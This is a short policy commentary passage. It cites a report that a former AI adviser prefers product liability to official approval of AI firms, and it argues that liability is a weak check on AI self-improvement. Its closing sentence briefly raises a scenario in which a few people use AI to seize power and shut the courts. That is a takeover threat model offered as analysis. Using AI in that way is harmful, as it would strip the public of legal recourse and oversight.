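*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks favours product liability over a system of official approval and thinks the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return. Under product liability, people harmed by an AI product could sue the company that made it. The European Union's stricter product liability rules, which cover software, apply from December 9, 2026.

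Liability doesn't require a startup to pay for audits in advance, and it lets injured people seek compensation without an agency's permission. But it is a poor limit on self-improvement. A company that uses a model only to build the next one hasn't sold a product to anyone, so there may be no customer to sue it. A company also can't lose more than it owns, which is far less than the damage from a catastrophe. And if a few people used AI to seize power, they could close the courts.
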